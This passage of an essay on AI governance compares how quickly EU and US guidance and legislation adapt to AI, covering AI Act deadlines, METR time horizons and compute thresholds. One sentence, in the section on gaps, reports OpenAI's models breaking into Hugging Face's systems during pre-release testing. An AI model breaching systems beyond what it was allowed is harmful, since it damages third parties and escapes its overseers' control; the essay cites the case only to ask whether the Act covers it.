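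No such statute helps a chip exporter that relied on the BIS's promise not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The government normally has five years to seek a civil penalty, so if an exporter shipped chips in June 2025 without a licence that only that rule required, the government could seek a penalty until June 2030, almost a year and a half after the next president takes office. A court would probably consider the penalty unfair, but the exporter's lawyers cannot promise that.

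## Whether guidance adapts to AI faster than legislation

Frequent changes to guidance cost companies money, but they may be worth it if they keep legal requirements up to date with the technology, which is the usual argument for leaving the details of AI law to regulators. In 2011, Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, described the "pacing problem": many laws are written as if technology didn't change, and the legislatures, agencies and courts that could update them have become slower. Marchant has since recommended soft law for AI because regulators and companies can adopt it without waiting for a legislature.

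Jacob Gersen and Eric Posner gave a more general defence of soft law in a 2008 article on resolutions that the US Congress passes without making law. People adjust to such a resolution because it suggests what lawmakers will do next. A resolution is easier to pass than a statute, and lawmakers can watch the response before they commit to a law. A regulator could likewise publish a threshold, see which companies it covers and then correct it. But Congress can turn its own resolution into law, and a regulator usually cannot do that with its guidance.

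The argument that guidance adapts to AI faster than legislation combines three claims: regulators publish a first text sooner than legislators do, they revise it sooner, and their revisions follow changes in what AI can do. The evidence differs for each claim.

### How long the first text takes

| Text | Start | Result | Time taken | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Proposed April 2021 | In force August 2024 | 39 months | None |
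| Standards for high-risk AI | Requested May 2023 | First one published October 2026 | 41 months | April 2025, then August 2025, both missed |
| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Drafting began September 2024 | Published July 2025 | 9 months | May 2025, missed by ten weeks |
| Guidelines on general-purpose models | Consultation April 2025 | Published July 2025 | 3 months | None |
| Guidelines on high-risk systems | Consultation June 2025 | Draft May 2026, no final text by early December | 18 months so far | 2 February 2026, missed |
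| Amendment to the AI Act | Proposed November 2025 | In force July 2026 | 8 months | 2 August 2026, met |

The table counts from the first public step, so it leaves out earlier preparation. It also makes guidance look faster than it is, because the Commission could not finish any of these texts until legislators had settled the Act.

The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models support Marchant's view, since they took three months and appeared before the duties applied. The second code of practice, on marking AI-generated content, was also ready in time, and Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that it had signatories before the transparency duties took effect.

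The other texts do not fit the theory. The first harmonised standard took two months longer than the whole AI Act, although the Commission had requested it more than a year before the Act came into force. According to the European Parliament's research service, the standards bodies were still developing the other standards in October 2026.

The high-risk guidelines are the clearest failure because Article 6(5) of the Act set a deadline for them. ActuIA's *The European Commission Launches a Public Consultation on High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) reports that the first consultation opened on 6 June 2025, eight months before the deadline. The Commission published its draft on 19 May 2026, three and a half months after the deadline. Some observers expected a final text by the end of 2026, but Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published*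 (2026) found no formal timetable, only a plan to finish before the rules take effect.

Duball (2026) reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that a Commission spokesperson attributed part of the delay to including as much feedback as possible. This suggests that issuing guidance quickly can conflict with making it legitimate. In 2024, India's technology ministry replaced its AI advisory after only two weeks, but it had held no public consultation before issuing the first one.

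Staffing is another likely cause. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists at least seven sets of guidelines the Commission planned to develop in 2026, on subjects from incident reports to transparency. Uuk cites a New York Times report that the AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people. That unit deals with general-purpose models and does not write all these guidelines, but the Office also has to enforce the Act.

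### Legislators changed the Act before the guidelines were final

Legislators amended the AI Act in less than half the time the Commission has already spent on the high-risk guidelines. The Official Journal dates the Parliament's position to 16 June 2026 and the Council's decision to 29 June. *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (EUbusiness, 2026) also reported the Council's approval on 29 June, so the adoption date of 29 May given by the European Parliament's research service is wrong. The presidents of both institutions signed the text on 8 July, and it came into force on 27 July, three days after publication.

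Legislators moved unusually fast. If they had missed 2 August, the original high-risk rules would have begun to apply without the standards and guidelines that companies were waiting for. Agreeing on a delay is also easier than agreeing on a new duty. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU mainly bought itself time.

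Raposo is right that most of the requirements for high-risk systems remain, but the amendment did more than postpone them. It also changed the definition of a safety component and banned systems that produce non-consensual intimate images. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not include that ban. The Parliament adopted its amendments in March, the negotiators reached agreement in May, and the ban has applied since 2 December 2026. The European Parliament and Council justified it by the spread of such systems since they had adopted the Act. Legislators thus responded to a new use of AI within months. The Commission could not have added the ban through its guidelines, which can only explain the eight bans already in the Act.

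Slow guidance was one of the reasons for the amendment. In recital 40, the legislators listed the late arrival of standards, common specifications and "alternative guidance" among their grounds for moving the dates. Duball reports that more than 110 European businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause, largely because these texts were missing. A senior Commission official, Renate Nikolay, told members of the Parliament in January that the amendment would give "a bit more time to work on either guidelines or specification or standards". This reverses the assumption behind soft law that regulators make up for a slow legislature.

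The statute was also about to change when the Commission published its draft, because negotiators had agreed on the amendment 12 days earlier. According to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), the draft already gave the postponed dates. But datalawgy (2026), in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, found that it still quoted the old definition of a safety component.

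Little of this work was wasted, because the Commission had interpreted the old wording much as legislators then rewrote it. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) describes the draft as covering systems whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. The new Article 3(14) uses almost the same test. In one of the Commission's examples, software that times a lift's doors can be a safety component even if its purpose is efficiency, because a fault could injure someone. This also fits the new Article 6(1b).

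The draft contains a more contentious reading that the Act does not state explicitly. Under the Act's wording, an AI system in a regulated product is high-risk only if the law requires a "third-party conformity assessment" of the product, meaning a check by an outside body. Osborne Clarke reports that the Commission instead looks for "enhanced regulatory scrutiny", so a product can qualify even if its manufacturer does the assessment alone, provided the manufacturer must apply harmonised standards. The firm considers this broader than a plain reading of the Act.

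According to recital 20, manufacturers of high-risk products may keep using a procedure based on harmonised standards if product law offers that choice. This partly supports the Commission, because it confirms that a product can be high-risk without an outside body inspecting it. But the article still requires a third-party assessment, and the recital does not replace that test with one of "enhanced scrutiny". If the final guidelines keep the Commission's wording, a court may well find that they widen the Act.

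### American rules and the ossification debate

American supporters of guidance often point to "ossification", the idea that notice and comment, White House review and the risk of lawsuits have made binding rules too slow to write. Some figures support them. In 2009 the GAO studied 16 federal rules and found that agencies took about four years on average to complete them, with a range from one year to almost 14. In a 2012 report on workplace safety, it found that OSHA took more than seven years on average to issue a standard.

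Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested the idea on much larger samples. In a 2010 article on federal rules from 1983 to 2006, they found that procedural requirements did not generally stop agencies from issuing rules in reasonable time, and that some were associated with faster completion. In 2012 they examined four decades of rules from the Department of the Interior and called the evidence for serious ossification mixed and relatively weak.

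Richard Pierce, another administrative lawyer, replied that most of the rules in the Yackees' data were minor and that the delays affect the important ones. Their data also cannot include rules that agencies never proposed because they expected the procedure to take too long. The GAO, by contrast, studied only 16 rules, some of them notoriously difficult. Together, the studies suggest that agencies write routine binding rules fairly quickly and major ones slowly.

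A rule on when an AI model is dangerous enough to regulate would be a major rule and could be slow to make, but guidance on contested questions can be slow too. The FDA took almost five years to turn its first draft guidance on software for doctors into a final version, longer than EU legislators took to pass the AI Act. Such delays seem to come largely from the difficulty and stakes of the question, which a regulator still faces if it avoids the formal procedure.

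### Revising guidance

A regulator can revise guidance in a day, but many do not. The American guidance on bank models lasted 15 years, for example, and the EDPB's draft on pseudonymised data is outdated. The European Commission has not changed the compute threshold it set in July 2025, although legislators have amended the AI Act since then.

Revisions that came quickly usually followed a change of president, pressure from industry or a court ruling, not progress in AI. American bank supervisors came closest to an exception when they adapted their validation rules to complex models in 2026. But they left out generative and agentic AI, in effect admitting that they could not yet write useful guidance on the newest systems.

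The AI Office has started to collect information that could help it revise its guidelines better. According to Uuk, in November 2026 it presented the Act's Advisory Forum with a review of technological developments, covering capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. The Office would still have to decide which results should lead it to change a guideline, and it has not announced a rule for doing so.

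### What a ten-month delay means

The research organisation METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with 50% success. METR timed human experts on the tasks and then tested the models on them. When the paper was published, the time horizon had been doubling about every seven months.

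In November 2026, METR reported that the horizon on its mostly software-related tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. The high-risk guidelines were ten months overdue at the start of December. Over that period the horizon would grow by a factor of:

2^(10 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 6.9

If models could complete two-hour tasks when the guidelines were due, they could complete tasks of almost 14 hours ten months later. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, task length would have grown by a factor of only 2.7. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong from early 2026, also supports the faster rate, with an earlier estimate of about tenfold growth a year. The post also predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November figure shows none yet.

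A sevenfold increase in the length of tasks AI can complete does not make guidelines outdated to the same degree. Software that ranks job applicants is profiling them no matter how capable it is, so the Commission's explanation of profiling will last. datalawgy reports that the Commission also wants to assess agentic systems as a whole, and would not exempt one component if the whole system materially influences a decision. This principle becomes more useful as agents take on longer tasks.

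The Commission's examples will become outdated sooner than its principles. An AI system that only sorts job applications might be exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task, but a later version that also checks references and suggests whom to interview would not be. An employer that updates its software without rechecking the classification could therefore start using a high-risk system without noticing.

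Faster guidance would not close every gap. According to the New York Times report that Uuk summarises, it is unclear whether the Act covers the break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. The Commission could argue that some duties for providers of models with systemic risk apply throughout a model's life, including development. If a court read the exemption more broadly, guidelines could not close the gap, and legislators would have to amend the Act.

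### Compute thresholds and efficiency gains

Thresholds age because developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Between July 2025, when the Commission set its threshold, and December 2026, 17 months passed. A model that took 10^23 FLOP at the beginning would therefore need about this much at the end:

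10^23 ÷ 6^(17 ÷ 12) ≈ 8 × 10^21

That is less than a tenth of the threshold. It is even below the 10^22 FLOP in the Commission's consultation draft.

| Assumed efficiency gain per year | Computation needed in December 2026 | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP | 21% |
| 6 times | 7.9 × 10^21 FLOP | 8% |
| 10 times | 3.8 × 10^21 FLOP | 4% |

The calculation assumes that the yearly gain stayed constant and applies equally to small and large models. It also assumes that benchmark scores fairly measure generality in the Act's sense. These assumptions are uncertain, but even at the slowest rate in the table, the threshold is almost five times too high to cover the same capabilities as in July 2025.

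The practical effect is probably smaller. Most developers use better methods to train better models with the same computation, so their models stay above the threshold. Cheaper chips also let more companies reach 10^23 FLOP. The main drawback is that the provider of a general-purpose model below the threshold may wrongly assume it has no duties.

A statement from Anthropic can be used to check the higher compute thresholds in statutes. On 4 December 2026, the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

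California's SB 53, a 2025 statute, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. If Anthropic counts operations as the statute does, including those for later fine-tuning, most of its 2026 models fall below that threshold. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained a single model above the threshold, but the statute's duty to publish a report on each new frontier model would not apply to the models below it.

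The AI Act's threshold for systemic risk is ten times lower, so it may cover many of these models for now. But if a developer trained one with 9 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 and efficiency improved sixfold a year, another developer could match it with less than 10^25 FLOP after about 15 months. Legislators provided for this by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or reach are comparable to those of models above it. The Commission would first have to find out about the model, and Kaplan's remark about public estimates suggests that it should not rely on outsiders for figures.

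Thresholds based on capability tests would avoid the efficiency problem, but tests also become outdated. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind its original measurements took people eight hours or less, so it had to build longer ones. A statute that fixed a pass mark on the 2025 tasks would soon have failed to separate the strongest models from merely good ones. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas tests of the finished model must wait until training ends.

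### Alternatives to guidance

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold by delegated act when algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware make this necessary. The act can take effect only after an objection period of three to six months, unless the European Parliament and Council both confirm earlier that they will not object. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, the computation needed for a given capability falls by about a third in three months and by almost 60% in six. That lag is tolerable for a threshold that the Commission might adjust once a year. The Commission would also need time to prepare the act, but it has spent far longer on the high-risk guidelines.

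The power is useful only if the Commission uses it, and the threshold is still the one legislators adopted in 2024. Even with a flexible instrument, changing the threshold would be controversial. Raising it would release some providers from their duties, and lowering it would bring in smaller companies at a time when the Commission is trying to reduce burdens.

Legislators could write a formula into the law that lowers the threshold each year to match expected efficiency gains, without a new decision. Companies could plan for the changes, but an error in the assumed rate would compound. If the law assumed a sixfold annual gain and the true one was threefold, the threshold would be four times too low after two years. The formula would therefore need regular correction, perhaps by delegated act.

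SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider each year whether the statute's definitions still fit the technology, and to recommend changes. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and Anthropic's figures are obviously relevant to them. The legislature decides whether to act on the recommendations. It passed SB 53 in about eight months, but only after the governor had vetoed a stricter bill the year before. Article 112 of the AI Act similarly requires the Commission to review the bans and the list of high-risk uses every year. These reviews make problems harder to overlook, but don't require anyone to fix them.

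A guideline could expire after two years unless the regulator renewed it and gave reasons. This would have forced bank supervisors to reconsider their 2011 letter several times. But useful guidance could also lapse because nobody had time to review it. In January 2021, the US health department adopted a rule under which most of its regulations would have expired unless it reviewed them on schedule. It withdrew the rule in 2022, before it took effect, partly because the reviews would have taken so much staff time. Expiry is safer for a single number or a list of examples than for a whole body of guidance.

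**Duties that wait for guidance.** In November 2025, the Commission proposed that the high-risk rules start some months after it confirmed that standards or other support were available, or on a final date if it never did. Companies would have had support before they had to comply, unless the final date came first. But the regulator's own delays would have postponed the law, and nobody could have planned for a firm date. Legislators instead chose fixed dates in December 2027 and August 2028. They also set new deadlines for supporting texts, including guidance by 2 September 2027 on how providers should monitor high-risk systems after sale. That leaves three months before the first high-risk rules apply, which is little time for a company that has to change its software.

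### Which tasks suit guidance

Legislators can combine legislation and guidance by setting the aim in the statute and leaving the measures to guidance. Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act and its code of practice on marking AI-generated content already work this way. If someone finds a way to remove today's watermarks, a revised code can recommend better ones without changing the statutory duty. The method fails if the aim is so vague that the guidance effectively determines what the law requires, as happened with the "unsafe or unsound" standard in US banking law.

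| Task | Suitable instrument | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Technical measures and test methods | Guidance or a code | They change often, and companies can use equivalents |
| Examples of covered and exempt systems | Guidance with a date and a yearly check | Examples age faster than the principle behind them |
| Indicative number for an open definition | Guidance with a review date | A wrong number does not change who is covered |
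| Number that triggers duties automatically | Delegated act | It changes legal duties, so legislators should be able to block it |
| New ban or new duty | Statute | Guidance can only explain duties that already exist |
| Exemption or later starting date | Statute, or a delegated act if the statute allows one | A promise not to enforce leaves the duty in place |

Incident reporting is a harder case. The kinds of incidents change quickly, which favours using guidance to set out what to report and how. But providers that have not signed the code can dispute whether they must report an attack that caused no serious harm. Legislators could settle that by adding serious cybersecurity breaches to the Act's definition of an incident, and the AI Office could keep the reporting form and technical examples up to date.
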